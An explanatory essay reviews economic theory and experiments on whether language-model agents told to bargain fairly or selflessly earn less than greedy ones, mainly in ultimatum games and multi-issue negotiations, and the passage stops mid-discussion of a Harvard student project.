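# Whether morally instructed language-model agents bargain worse than self-interested ones

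## What is being compared, and what bargaining worse means

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it a task and some power to act. One task they have begun to give agents is bargaining over a price, a lease or a supply contract. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents for deals with suppliers. The person or organisation an agent bargains for is its principal, who bears the loss when the agent does badly. In the retail price negotiations that Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than they did when both sides had equally capable ones. An agent committed another buyer, who had hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, to paying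 $900.

A principal can also ask an agent to bargain ethically, which raises the question of whether that principal, or anyone else, ends up with less. An agent told to be fair may give away money that a selfish agent would have kept, but a selfish agent gets nothing if the other side refuses its demands. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on the other party and on what counts as a loss.

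### How the instruction reaches the agent

Whoever deploys an agent writes a system prompt, a block of text that comes before the conversation and that the other side normally never sees. The model generates each reply from a single input containing the prompt and the conversation so far, so the same model behaves differently when the prompt changes. Nothing enforces the prompt, and it affects behaviour only to the extent that training has made the model follow such instructions.

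A moral instruction is a prompt that binds the agent to some ethical aim, while a self-interested instruction directs it to maximise its own payoff or its principal's. Each can be as short as one sentence. *Moral Choice and Collective Reasoning*, a Harvard student project by Amangeldi, DellaMaria and colleagues, gave some agents the moral instruction "You value fairness, cooperation, and positive-sum outcomes" and others the self-interested instruction "You pursue your own financial gain only."

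The students misleadingly call their self-interested condition "neutral". A model's default behaviour is how it bargains when the prompt mentions neither morality nor self-interest, and that behaviour need not be selfish. When Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, left out any such instruction, some models picked the division of money with the largest total, while others tended to favour their own gain. So a study that compares a fair prompt with a greedy one does not show how much a principal loses by using the fair prompt instead of giving neither instruction.

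Some prompts also contain conflicting instructions. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told certain agents that they were selfless, and defined a selfless person as "someone who is willing to give everything to others". In the same prompt, they told every agent that made offers, including the selfless ones, "Your goal is to maximize your share of the money." They did not give this instruction to the agents that received offers.

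### Three bargaining situations

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a division of a sum of money. The other player, the responder, either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer offers $2. A responder who cares only about money should accept, because $2 is more than nothing, and a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. Human responders often refuse anyway, giving up $2 to deny the proposer $8. The classic game allows one offer, but Yadav and colleagues let their agents play for up to five rounds, so a responder who refuses in the first round loses nothing yet and may get a better offer in the second.

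A party's disagreement payoff is what it receives if there is no deal. In the ultimatum game this is zero for both players, but that is rare in real bargaining. For example, someone selling a bicycle might have a firm offer of $60 from a neighbour, while the buyer could get an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $100. If they agree on $75, the seller gains $15 over the neighbour's offer and the buyer saves $25. The joint surplus, the total gain of both parties over their disagreement payoffs, is $40. Any price between $60 and $100 produces the same joint surplus but divides it differently. Outside that range, one party would do better with an impasse (no deal), so agreement is not good in itself. If $500 was the most the phone was worth to the iPhone buyer, the agent should have walked away.

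When parties negotiate several issues at once, the total surplus depends on the agreement they reach. For example, a landlord and a tenant might need to agree on the length of the lease and whether the landlord will repaint the flat. The landlord values a long lease at 80 points and not repainting at 20, while the tenant values repainting at 80 and a short lease at 20. If they compromise halfway on both issues, each gets 50 points, for a total of 100. If the landlord gets the long lease and the tenant gets the repainting, each gets 80 points, for a total of 160. Negotiation scholars call this exchange of concessions log-rolling. An agent that takes fairness to mean splitting every issue down the middle will miss this trade and settle for the total of 100.

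### Own payoff, agreement rate, joint surplus

An agent's own payoff is what it secures for its principal. Its agreement rate is the share of its negotiations that end in a deal. Joint surplus is the total gain to both sides. An agent can easily do worse on own payoff and better on the other two. In a hypothetical $10 ultimatum game, a fair proposer always offers half and every responder accepts, while a hard proposer keeps $8 and 70% of responders accept. The fair proposer averages $5 per game, less than the hard proposer's $5.60, but it has a higher agreement rate and an average joint surplus of $10 rather than $7.

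| Proposer | Keeps in each deal | Agreement rate | Own payoff per game | Joint surplus per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Hard | $8 | 70% | $5.60 | $7.00 |

Fairness costs this principal 60 cents a game, while responders average $5.00 with the fair proposer and $1.40 with the hard one. Whether the fair agent bargains worse depends as much on the responders as on the agent. The hard proposer gets $8 from each accepted offer, so it averages more than the fair proposer's $5 only if responders accept more than 62.5% of the time. If 60% accept, the hard proposer averages $4.80 and does worse on all three measures.

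Counting only completed deals can exaggerate the advantage of hard bargaining. The hard proposer earns $8 per completed deal and the fair one $5, but the gap shrinks to 60 cents when impasses count as zeros. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found a similar split in a tournament of about 120,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts 253 entrants had written. In multi-issue talks, agents with warmer prompts earned fewer points per completed deal but more overall. A principal who will use an agent many times should care about the overall figure.

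Vaccaro and colleagues also recorded the opposing agent's own rating of how satisfied it was afterwards. Satisfaction matters to a principal who hopes to deal with the same supplier again, and the payoff of a single game doesn't measure it.

### Kinds of moral instruction

Researchers tend to use labels like "prosocial" and "helpful" for rather different things. For example, an agent might have to choose among four divisions of money, listed with its own share first: 7 and 1, 5 and 5, 4 and 10, or 0 and 11. A self-interested agent takes 7 and 1. Three other agents, each moral in some ordinary sense, would choose differently from one another. One with a fairness norm takes 5 and 5, one that cares about the total takes 4 and 10, and a thorough altruist, who counts only the other player's gain, takes 0 and 11.

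Horton and colleagues tested several such aims in the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other cannot reject the split. Agents told to care only about equity chose equal outcomes, and agents told to care about efficiency chose the largest total. The Harvard prompt includes instructions to pursue both fairness and "positive-sum outcomes." When the sum of money is fixed, an even split that both sides accept satisfies both instructions. When the total can grow, the instructions may conflict, and in that case the prompt alone does not determine what a faithful agent would do.

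Self-interested instructions vary in a similar way, since they can be selfish or competitive. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2023) uses separate prompts for selfish, competitive, altruistic and cooperative agents. A selfish responder offered $2 out of $10 should accept. A competitive responder wants to beat the other player, so it should refuse, because accepting leaves it $6 behind and refusing leaves both with nothing. One entrant in the MIT tournament told an agent that "fairness or perception does not matter—only winning," which is a competitive instruction and a poor one for a principal who simply wants money.

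Honesty is different because it limits what an agent may say but not what it may ask for. An honest seller can demand the highest price in town but cannot invent a rival buyer. This restriction may still lead to worse deals. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of agents that bargain with incomplete information, further training either the buyer or the seller to maximise its own gain made that agent a stronger but less honest bargainer. The result concerns training rather than prompts, but it suggests that honesty and generosity need separate tests.

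A friendly manner is the trait most easily mistaken for a moral aim. In the MIT tournament, the prompt for an agent called "Therapist 2.0" began, as MIT Sloan quotes it, "Your goal over anything else is to build rapport." But it also told the agent to get "every drop of value" from the deal, so the agent's aim was still self-interested. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, two copies of one model trained by bargaining with each other, and their language stayed bland even as their offers became so bad for the other side that it would have done better to walk away. Evidence that warm agents do well therefore does not by itself show that fair or generous ones do.

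Finally, a principal may impose a demand that the agent must not trade away at any price, such as a ban on timber from a protected forest. Philosophers and psychologists call a value sacred when someone refuses to exchange it for money. A generous agent can always concede a little more, but an agent under such a ban will reach an impasse if the seller has no other timber, however good the price.

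### Who bargains with whom

Finally, the comparison has to specify the opponent's instruction. A pair of agents is matched if both have the same kind of instruction, and mixed otherwise. The Harvard students used matched pairs. Two agents with the fairness prompt always reached a deal, while two with the self-interested prompt did so less than half the time. This is evidence about what happens when everybody changes instructions at once, but a single principal controls only one agent and cannot choose the other side's prompt.

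Two hypothetical sets of results for a $10 game show how much is missing. The matched pairs have the same results in both. All figures are average payoffs per game, with impasses counted as zero.

| Pairing | If the moral agent yields | If the moral agent resists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral with moral | $5 each | $5 each |
| Self-interested with self-interested | $2.50 each | $2.50 each |
| Moral with self-interested | Moral $2, self-interested $8 | Moral $3, self-interested $4 |

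In the column where the moral agent yields, a principal facing a moral opponent gets $8 with a self-interested agent and $5 with a moral one. Against a self-interested opponent, the figures are $2.50 and $2. The self-interested prompt pays better against either opponent, even though a pair of moral agents earns twice as much as a pair of self-interested ones. In the column where the moral agent resists, the moral prompt pays better, with $5 instead of $4 against a moral opponent and $3 instead of $2.50 against a self-interested one. Exploitation happens only in mixed pairs, so a researcher who ran only matched pairs would see $5 and $2.50 in both cases and could not tell whether the moral agent yields or resists.

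One way to get mixed pairs is to hold the opponent fixed and vary a single agent. Phelps and Russell did this with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They changed the persona in the model's prompt and set it against partners that followed fixed strategies. This design isolates the effect of the prompt, but only against those partners, and an undemanding partner may not expose a weakness. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents built on GPT-4o could earn about as much as human players while bargaining quite differently. The humans kept to roughly fair exchanges, while the models made concessions to win acceptance. The models might not match human earnings against an opponent that takes every concession and asks for another.

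The most complete design tests every pairing of instructions. Yadav and colleagues did this with greedy, fair and selfless agents in both roles, which makes nine combinations, including a selfless proposer with a greedy responder and the reverse. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) varied the models on both sides but the moral framing on only one. Its fifteen agents met one another in talks where one agent asks another for money for a cause, and only the agent that asks wrote under one of two moral framings.

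Tournaments such as the one at MIT also pair every agent with every other, but they usually rank agents by an average, which depends on who entered. In the column above where the moral agent resists, a self-interested agent averages $3.85 in a field that is nine-tenths moral, while a moral agent averages $3.20 in a field that is nine-tenths self-interested. Someone who compared those two scores would pick the self-interested prompt, even though the moral prompt earns more against either opponent in that column.

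## Why moral motives can weaken or strengthen a bargainer

Whether a moral agent yields to a selfish opponent or resists it depends on what the agent's morality leads it to refuse. Economists and psychologists had studied this problem in people long before it arose for language models, and much of their work builds on the finding that a person who dislikes unfairness will sometimes turn down money. Refusing loses that person money if the other side does not expect it, but an opponent who expects a refusal has reason to offer more.

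### The responder's threshold

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wanted to explain why people share money fairly evenly in the ultimatum game but behave in competitive markets as if they cared only about themselves. They assumed that some people are selfish and that others also dislike unequal outcomes, a trait they call inequity aversion. If two people receive x₁ and x₂, the first person's utility (how good the outcome is by that person's own standards) is

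U₁ = x₁ − α·max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β·max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

A person loses α units of utility for every dollar they are behind, or β for every dollar they are ahead. For a selfish person, both numbers are zero. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, since people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep β below 1, because a person with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with an α of 4 would pay a dollar to take $1.25 from an opponent who is ahead.

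The responder's behaviour follows in a few lines. Let the sum be 1 and let the proposer offer a share s of less than half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the responder who accepts is behind by 1 − 2s and gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s). Refusing leaves both players with nothing, which means no money, no gap and a utility of zero. The responder therefore accepts when s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, or, rearranged, when

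s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

| Dislike of being behind (α) | Smallest acceptable share | On $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 0% | $0 |
| 1/3 | 20% | $4.00 |
| 3/4 | 30% | $6.00 |
| 1 | 33.3% | $6.67 |
| 4 | 44.4% | $8.89 |

Even a mild dislike of being behind produces a substantial threshold, but no value of α raises it to half. A responder offered half or more always accepts, because the only way to remove a gap in their own favour is to reject the offer, which destroys the whole sum.

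Suppose a selfish proposer has $20 to divide and knows that the responder's α is 1. It offers $6.67 and keeps $13.33. If it knew the responder was selfish, it would offer a cent. The fair-minded responder takes home $6.66 more than a selfish one would, but by its own standards it gains almost nothing, because its dislike of the gap cancels the money. A principal who counts only dollars can therefore do better by sending someone who cares about fairness than someone who doesn't.

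The advantage disappears if the proposer doesn't know the responder is fair-minded. If the proposer assumes the responder is selfish and offers $1, the fair-minded responder refuses and gets nothing, whereas a selfish one would have accepted the dollar.

A proposer often knows only what share of responders are fair-minded. If it offers everyone $6.67, everyone accepts and it keeps $13.33. If it offers a cent, only the selfish accept, so it averages about $20 times their share of the population. The higher offer earns the proposer more when over a third of responders are fair-minded. Selfish responders then get $6.67 too, because others would refuse less. If only a quarter are fair-minded, the proposer offers a cent and averages about $15, and the fair-minded refuse and get nothing.

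In that last case, refusing costs the responder only a cent, but being slightly more demanding than most others costs far more. If 96 of 100 responders have an α of 3/4 and accept $6, while the other four have an α of 1 and insist on $6.67, the proposer averages $13.44 by offering $6 and $13.33 by offering $6.67. It therefore offers $6, and the four more demanding responders each turn it down.

People in experiments behave roughly as the model implies. Across the ultimatum-game studies that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 60 to 80% of offers were between 40 and 50% of the sum, only about 3% were below 20%, and responders often refused low offers. The pattern held even among Indonesian participants bargaining over three months' income. But Fehr and Schmidt already had these results when they built the model. The model also includes only final payoffs, while a responder may refuse an offer to punish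 the proposer's unkind intention. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter but leave them out to keep the mathematics manageable. Other moral motives need other formulas, such as the Kantian utility function researchers have used to train agents.

The responder's strength comes from the α in the formula, which measures a rather self-regarding part of fairness, the dislike of getting less than the other person. A selfless responder who is glad of every dollar the proposer keeps has no reason to refuse any offer, so it accepts one cent, just as a selfish responder does. A competitive responder refuses low offers, as a fair-minded one does, so an experimenter who sees an agent turn down $2 out of $20 cannot tell from that alone whether the agent is fair or spiteful.

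### What the proposer gives up

For a proposer, the parameter that matters is β, the dislike of being ahead. Giving away one dollar narrows the proposer's lead by two, which is worth 2β to it, so a proposer with a β above one half keeps giving until the split is even. With a β below one half, it offers exactly what a selfish proposer would if it knows the responder's α. If it doesn't know α, even this milder dislike of being ahead can raise its offer. Suppose again that a quarter of responders have an α of 1 and the rest are selfish. A selfish proposer with $20 offers a cent. A proposer with a β of 0.4 values keeping the whole sum at only about 12, because its dislike of the $20 lead subtracts 8, and the one-in-four risk of refusal lowers the average to 9. Offering $6.67, which both types of responder accept, is worth 10.67 to it, so it makes the higher offer.

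With $20 to divide, a proposer with a β above one half keeps $10 regardless of the responder. That is almost $10 less than a selfish proposer could keep against a responder known to be selfish, and $3.33 less than it could keep against one with an α of 1. If proposers can't tell responders apart and a quarter of responders are fair-minded, the difference is about $5 a game. The fair proposer never earns more than a selfish proposer with the same information could expect, because the selfish one can also offer half whenever that pays best. But it can earn more than a selfish proposer who misjudges responders. If 60% of responders have an α of 1 and a selfish proposer offers everyone $1, the selfish proposer averages $7.60, compared with the fair proposer's $10.

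Refusing an offer protects a responder only when it reduces the proposer's payoff. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière in which several responders competed for one proposer's offer. A responder who refused left the money to a rival who accepted, and still earned less than the proposer. By the fifth and last round, 71% of responders had set their minimum acceptable offer at zero, and the average offer had dropped to 15% of the sum. The experiment was small, but the reasoning is sound, and it implies that a fair-minded agent selling in a crowded market shouldn't expect its scruples to raise the price.

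### Commitment, and how it fails

A selfish responder can also announce that it will refuse anything under $6.67, but a proposer who knows it is selfish will offer a cent anyway and expect it to accept. The fair-minded responder intends to refuse low offers when it makes the same announcement.

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argues that a bargainer can gain an advantage by visibly losing the power to concede. When a range of prices would suit both sides better than no deal, each side would concede rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. The advantage therefore goes to a side that can show it is unable to concede. In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now leave him worse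 off than walking away, because he would gain less than $4,000 from the purchase and lose $5,000 on the bet. A seller who sees the bet, and who would rather have $16,000 than keep the house, has to accept $16,000.

The bet helps the buyer only if he cannot undo it and the seller learns of it before making a commitment of his own. If the bet could be undone, the seller could pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer. Schelling applied the same reasoning to people who bargain for others. A principal can give an agent instructions that are difficult or impossible to change, and this helps if the other side can see the instructions and see that they are inflexible. A language-model agent with a fixed system prompt meets only part of that condition, because the other side normally doesn't see the prompt. The agent can say that its instructions forbid it to accept less than half, but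 a greedy agent can make the same claim.

A moral demand can be easier to commit to than an arbitrary figure. Schelling doubted that anyone could commit convincingly to a figure like $2.07½, since the neighbouring figures are just as good. A bargainer who commits to a principle, such as profit sharing or an equal split, can hold more firmly to the figure that follows from it. But principles need interpreting, and an opponent who shows that "proportionate contributions" has several meanings may talk the bargainer out of their position. A person who treats a demand as sacred is even harder to move than someone committed to a principle.

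When both sides of a bargain commit to their demands, they reach an impasse if the demands add up to more than there is to divide. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter, each bound by an offer from the moment of signing it. If the buyer signs for $16,000 while the seller is signing for $19,000, there is no sale, though both might have been happy with $17,500. Commitments to fairness can conflict in the same way. Two agents dividing $20 can agree if each insists on half. But if one insists on half because it considers an equal split fair, and the other insists on 70% because it did 70% of the work, their demands total $24 and they get nothing.

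Real commitments tend to be less than absolute, which can make matters worse. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes a 1982 model by Crawford in which each side can back down from its demand at a cost that only it knows. When high costs are unlikely, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own) carries some risk of disagreement. In a simplified example where each side's commitment holds one time in ten, a bargainer who attempts one has a 9% chance of standing firm while the opponent backs down and only a 1% chance that both get stuck, so the attempt is tempting and both sides make it. If commitments hold nine times in ten, the chance of standing firm alone is still 9%, but the chance of getting stuck is 81%.

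In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) reach a related conclusion for groups whose members can declare in advance that they will reject any proposal below some threshold. When everyone must agree, an inefficient equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if the declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. The likelihood of binding matters for agents that usually, but not always, obey their prompts. However, both results concern players who choose their commitments strategically, whereas an agent whose principal wrote "be fair" into its prompt did not choose that commitment.

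### Prosocial and selfish people at the table

In a negotiation over several issues, the two sides can also increase their combined gains by trading concessions. Psychologists have the better evidence on this kind of negotiation. They call negotiators prosocial if they care about both sides' results, and egoistic or individualistic if they care only about their own. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000), the main synthesis, is a meta-analysis that statistically pools 28 earlier studies.

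The psychologists tested two theories against each other. Morton Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition implies that prosocial negotiators should do better together in general. Dual concern theory, from Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin, implies that they should do better only if they have high resistance to yielding, meaning they are unwilling to drop their own targets. Two considerate people with no firm targets tend to split every issue down the middle and miss the better deal, as the landlord and tenant did when they compromised on both points. If each wants the other to do well but won't accept a poor result for themselves, they have to look for a trade.

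The pooled results supported dual concern theory. Prosocial negotiators argued and threatened less, did more joint problem-solving and reached higher joint outcomes than egoistic ones, but only when resistance to yielding was high or the experimenters had not specified it. The results also varied with whether a study had been published, how it had recruited its participants and how it treated pairs who failed to agree. Leaving out those pairs makes hard bargainers look more successful than they are, as in the earlier $10 example.

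In *Negotiation processes and outcomes in prosocially and egoistically motivated groups* (1999), three-person groups of students had fewer impasses and found more mutually beneficial agreements when they worked for a team reward than when each worked for an individual one. However, *The impact of social value orientations on negotiator cognition and behavior* (1995), a study of 133 Dutch undergraduates, found that those with a prosocial disposition demanded less and conceded more than the others, which helps the opponent and may hurt the side they represent.

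Most of this research compared pairs with the same motive. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Acar-Burkay, Schei and Warlop, 2020) added mixed pairs, and its results make the advantage of prosocial pairs look less secure. The experiment gave 216 business students written instructions from an imaginary management, which makes it unusually close to prompting an agent. Individualists read that they should "act purely out of self-interest", and cooperators read that their main objective was to maximise the joint profit. The students had 25 minutes to agree on the fee, duration and royalty for a patent licence. Each saw only their own profit chart, and neither knew the other's instructions. Three of the 108 pairs failed to agree. The main analysis excluded them, but including them did not change the direction of the results.

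Settling every issue at the midpoint would have produced a joint profit of 4,000, and the best possible trade 5,200. Pairs of cooperators averaged 4,482 and pairs of individualists 4,484, so the cooperative instruction gained them nothing. Mixed pairs averaged 4,726. The individual profits show who received the difference:

| Own instruction | Against a cooperator | Against an individualist |
|---|---|---|
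| Cooperative | 2,241 | 2,272 |
| Individualistic | 2,453 | 2,242 |

In mixed pairs, the individualist earned more than the cooperator, but cooperators made about as much against individualists as against each other. The extra profit came from better trades. In the transcripts, both members of a mixed pair spent more of their turns on problem-solving than people in matched pairs did, which may explain why the trades were better. Instructing a bargainer to be selfish gained the principal about 210 points against a cooperator and nothing against another individualist.

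Cooperation also had a benefit that the profit figures don't include. Seven months later, Acar-Burkay and colleagues asked the students how willing they would be to negotiate with the same person again. On a seven-point scale, students from cooperative pairs averaged 5.6, those from mixed pairs 5.2 and those from individualistic pairs 4.4. Only 40% of the students replied, so these averages are less reliable than the profit figures.

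This is one experiment with one task, and the differences in joint profit are only just statistically significant by the usual test. Its result conflicts with the meta-analysis by De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, which found a prosocial advantage in studies where, as here, participants received no instruction about resistance to yielding. Acar-Burkay and colleagues expected no advantage because people without such instruction in an older experiment had behaved much like people with low resistance. Their cooperators may have been too quick to settle, but nobody measured that. Telling both sides to cooperate may not increase joint profit unless each also has a target to defend.

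### What to expect from agents

If agents behave like the bargainers in these theories, the effect of moral motives should depend heavily on whether the agent proposes or responds. A fair-minded proposer should earn less than a selfish one that judges its opponents well, and the gap should be widest against responders who accept anything. A fair-minded responder can earn more than a selfish one, but a selfless responder should earn no more than a selfish one.

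Whether fairness helps a responder should depend on what the proposer knows. The cleanest test would keep the responder's prompt fixed and vary only whether the proposer can read it. Showing the prompt should raise offers, and hiding it should lead to refusals. Games with several rounds, like those of Yadav and colleagues, fall in between, because the proposer can learn something about the responder from an early refusal. A selfish responder can also bluff in these games by refusing at first, which should shrink the difference between fair and selfish responders.

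Willingness to refuse should matter most when agents are negotiating several issues at once. Agents told to care about both sides and given a firm minimum should find more of the available surplus than agents told only to be considerate. If the other side also has a firm minimum, however, the two may reach an impasse. If fair-minded responders earn less than selfish ones even when the proposers have read their prompts, either the proposers are not using what they know or the responders are not refusing unfair offers as their instructions imply.

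## Fair, selfless and greedy agents in the ultimatum game

If language models bargain as the theory says people do, a fair agent should lose money when it makes offers and may gain some when it receives them. Testing this requires pairing fair and greedy agents with each other in both roles, as Yadav and colleagues did.

### Nine pairings over $10

Their agents had up to five rounds to divide $10. After each refusal the proposer made a new offer, but after a fifth refusal both players got nothing. Besides defining a selfless person, the prompt described a greedy person as one who "only cares about themselves" and a fair person as one willing to share equally. It then assigned the agent one of the three dispositions. Neither player knew the other's disposition, though both could see all earlier offers and replies.

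Yadav and colleagues ran all nine pairings of proposer and responder on six models from 2024 and early 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, two of Meta's Llama models, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The same model played both sides of each game. They also varied how the agents prepared for each move. Some answered directly, some thought step by step, and others first answered questions about their own beliefs and desires, the other player's, or both. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 2,700 games, or 300 per pairing.

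The researchers primarily wanted to know how human the agents' choices looked, so their main scores measure distance from expected human behaviour rather than money. The averages per game below are calculated from the payouts they list for each set of ten games, with impasses counted as zero.

| Proposer | Responder | Agreement rate | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
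| Greedy | Greedy | 94% | $5.54 | $3.86 |
| Greedy | Fair | 90% | $5.01 | $3.99 |
| Greedy | Selfless | 96% | $5.96 | $3.61 |
| Fair | Greedy | 81% | $3.70 | $4.40 |
| Fair | Fair | 100% | $5.03 | $4.97 |
| Fair | Selfless | 89% | $4.43 | $4.47 |
| Selfless | Greedy | 87% | $1.58 | $7.17 |
| Selfless | Fair | 83% | $2.51 | $5.83 |
| Selfless | Selfless | 88% | $2.15 | $6.60 |

Fair pairs agreed in every game. The players always had exactly $10 to divide, so their joint surplus depended only on how often they agreed, and fair pairs had the largest. Greedy pairs lost an average of about 60 cents a game to impasses, and selfless pairs lost about twice as much.

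A greedy proposer earned far more than a fair one against greedy or selfless responders, but about the same against fair responders. When the greedy proposer made a deal with a fair responder, it took 56% of the money, but it failed to make a deal in one game out of ten, which cancelled the gain.

In these games, fairness cost proposers most against greedy responders, $1.84 a game compared with $1.53 against selfless ones, although the theory implied that it should cost most against responders who accept anything. When greedy responders kept refusing an even split, fair proposers offered more. They gave up 54% of the money in completed deals and still failed to reach a deal in almost a fifth of games. With Llama 3.3, a fair proposer that first reasoned about both players' states of mind kept only $3.30 a game.

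Against a greedy proposer, fair responders averaged $3.99, compared with $3.86 for greedy responders and $3.61 for selfless ones. The theory predicts this order, but the 13-cent gap between fair and greedy responders is too small to rely on, and greedy responders did better than fair ones with GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. A small gap was to be expected because the game has five rounds, which lets a greedy responder bluff by refusing early offers.

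### Which instruction pays

A principal often can't know whether its agent will be making offers or receiving them. If it is equally likely to do either, its average payoff per game looks like this:

| Own agent | Against a greedy agent | Against a fair agent | Against a selfless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $4.70 | $4.70 | $6.56 |
| Fair | $3.85 | $5.00 | $5.13 |
| Selfless | $2.59 | $3.49 | $4.38 |

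The best instruction depends on how the opponent is instructed. A greedy agent earns 85 cents more than a fair one against a greedy opponent, but 30 cents less against a fair opponent. If everyone else's agents are all fair or all greedy, a principal therefore has no reason to choose differently. When opponents are a mix of the two, a fair agent earns more than a greedy one only if about three-quarters or more of them are fair. A selfless agent earns the least against any opponent.

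Greed beat fairness against greedy opponents with all six models, but fairness beat greed against fair opponents with only four. With the other two, GPT-4o and DeepSeek, greed was slightly ahead. Much of fairness's average advantage against fair opponents comes from Llama 3.1, the smallest model, whose greedy responders often refused equal splits until the rounds ran out. A cautious reading is that a greedy agent gains little or nothing against a fair one, while a fair agent loses a lot against a greedy one.

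The prompts may also have made selfless agents look worse, because they told even selfless proposers to maximise their own share. In one transcript, a selfless proposer running on Llama 3.1 tried to reconcile the two instructions and decided on $5 each, but then offered $2 and kept $8.

### When an offer is too generous

Two selfless agents can reach an impasse, just as two greedy ones can. Yadav and colleagues expected a selfless proposer to keep no more than $3 of the $10 and a selfless responder to accept no more than $4. If both held to those limits, neither would take the remaining $3, so they would fail to agree and both would get nothing.

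Early in the game, it can make sense for a selfless responder to refuse an offer of $8 in the hope that the proposer will keep more next time. In the fifth round this no longer works, because a refusal also takes away the proposer's $2. An agent that still refuses is being rigid, since it keeps to its threshold even though this hurts the person it wants to help. But if the proposer offers the whole $10, a refusal costs the proposer nothing, so a responder who cares only about the proposer has no reason to prefer accepting or refusing.

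Llama 3.3 accounted for 26 of the 37 games in which selfless agents failed to agree. When it answered directly, its selfless proposers offered everything and its selfless responders accepted in all ten games. When it first had to answer questions about its own beliefs, they agreed in only one of ten. Reminding the agent of its disposition seems to have made it apply the disposition more literally, though ten games per condition is a small sample.

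The same model accounts for 37 of the 50 impasses between selfless proposers and fair responders. A fair-minded responder in Fehr and Schmidt's model would accept any offer above half, but an agent that takes fairness to mean an exactly equal split has to refuse both $3 and $7.

Some other failures are hard to explain by the agents' dispositions. When GPT-4o answered directly, a selfless proposer and a greedy responder failed to agree in all ten games, although one wanted to give money away and the other wanted to take it. When the same pair thought step by step, they agreed on the first offer every time. Across all nine pairings, agreement was 80% when agents answered directly and 96% when they thought step by step. Much of the apparent harm from greed or generosity in the direct-answer games is therefore probably due to poor play.

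### Where greedy proposers settled

Greedy proposers kept 56% of the money in completed deals with fair responders, 59% with greedy ones and 62% with selfless ones. Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to ask for at least 70%. They suggest that developers' training makes models too cooperative to play an extreme role faithfully. They may be right, but a modest settlement is weak evidence for this. A greedy person who asked for $8 and was refused four times would also take $5 in the last round, because the alternative is nothing.

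Along with each offer, an agent had to label its strategy, choosing from a menu that ran from "propose very greedily" to "propose very generously". The first published version of the study reported that greedy proposers came closer to expected human behaviour when they chose a strategy that did not fit their greed. The researchers later withdrew this claim in a correction because it came from an error in the analysis code. The code had compared real choices with combinations that never occurred, since no greedy agent had labelled its opening offer generous. It had also counted an agent that kept $8 as off target, though the researchers' own range for greed began at $7. The correction also withdrew a claim that agents went wrong when their disposition called for refusing a fair offer, but it left the agreement rates and payoffs unchanged.

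The revised study adds games with four newer models, with ten games per condition: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and the smaller GPT-5.4 nano. These games included greedy and selfless proposers but not fair ones, so they cannot show whether a fair proposer still does as well as a greedy one against fair responders. They do show that the outcome depends heavily on whether the responder refuses.

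When Claude Opus 4.8 answered directly, greedy proposers ended with exactly $5 against both fair and greedy responders, and all of those games went to the fifth round. Against selfless responders, they took $9 in the first round of every game. Yadav and colleagues describe Claude as proposing an even split to fair and greedy responders, but their scores for its opening offers are in the greedy range, which means it asked for $7 or more. It then conceded because the other agent would not. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved similarly, settling for half against fair and greedy responders and taking $8.50 from selfless ones.

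Instructing a Claude responder to be fair was therefore worth $5 to its principal, the same as instructing it to be greedy. Instructing it to be selfless was worth $1.

Claude's selfless agents took their instructions even more literally than Llama's did. In all ten games where two of them met and answered directly, the proposer offered the entire $10 in every round, and the responder refused it four times before accepting it on the fifth. These pairs always reached a deal, but GPT-5.4 nano's selfless agents often did not. When answering directly, its selfless proposers reached a deal with fair responders in only three games out of ten, and with greedy responders in three as well. In the three deals with greedy responders, the selfless proposer kept the whole $10 and the responder accepted nothing, which looks more like confusion about the roles than like selflessness or greed.

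### One offer and $20

In the Harvard student project by Amangeldi and colleagues, the proposer made one offer out of $20 and the responder accepted or refused it. A greedy agent therefore could not recover from an excessive demand in later rounds, as it could in a five-round game. The students set 18 models from six developers against one another, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In some games, they told each agent which model it was facing.

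With the fairness instruction, proposers offered exactly $10 and responders always accepted. With the self-interested instruction, agents agreed in 41.9% of games when they did not know the other model and in 48.5% when they did.

An agreement rate converts easily into average earnings, because every deal pays out $20 in total and every impasse pays nothing.

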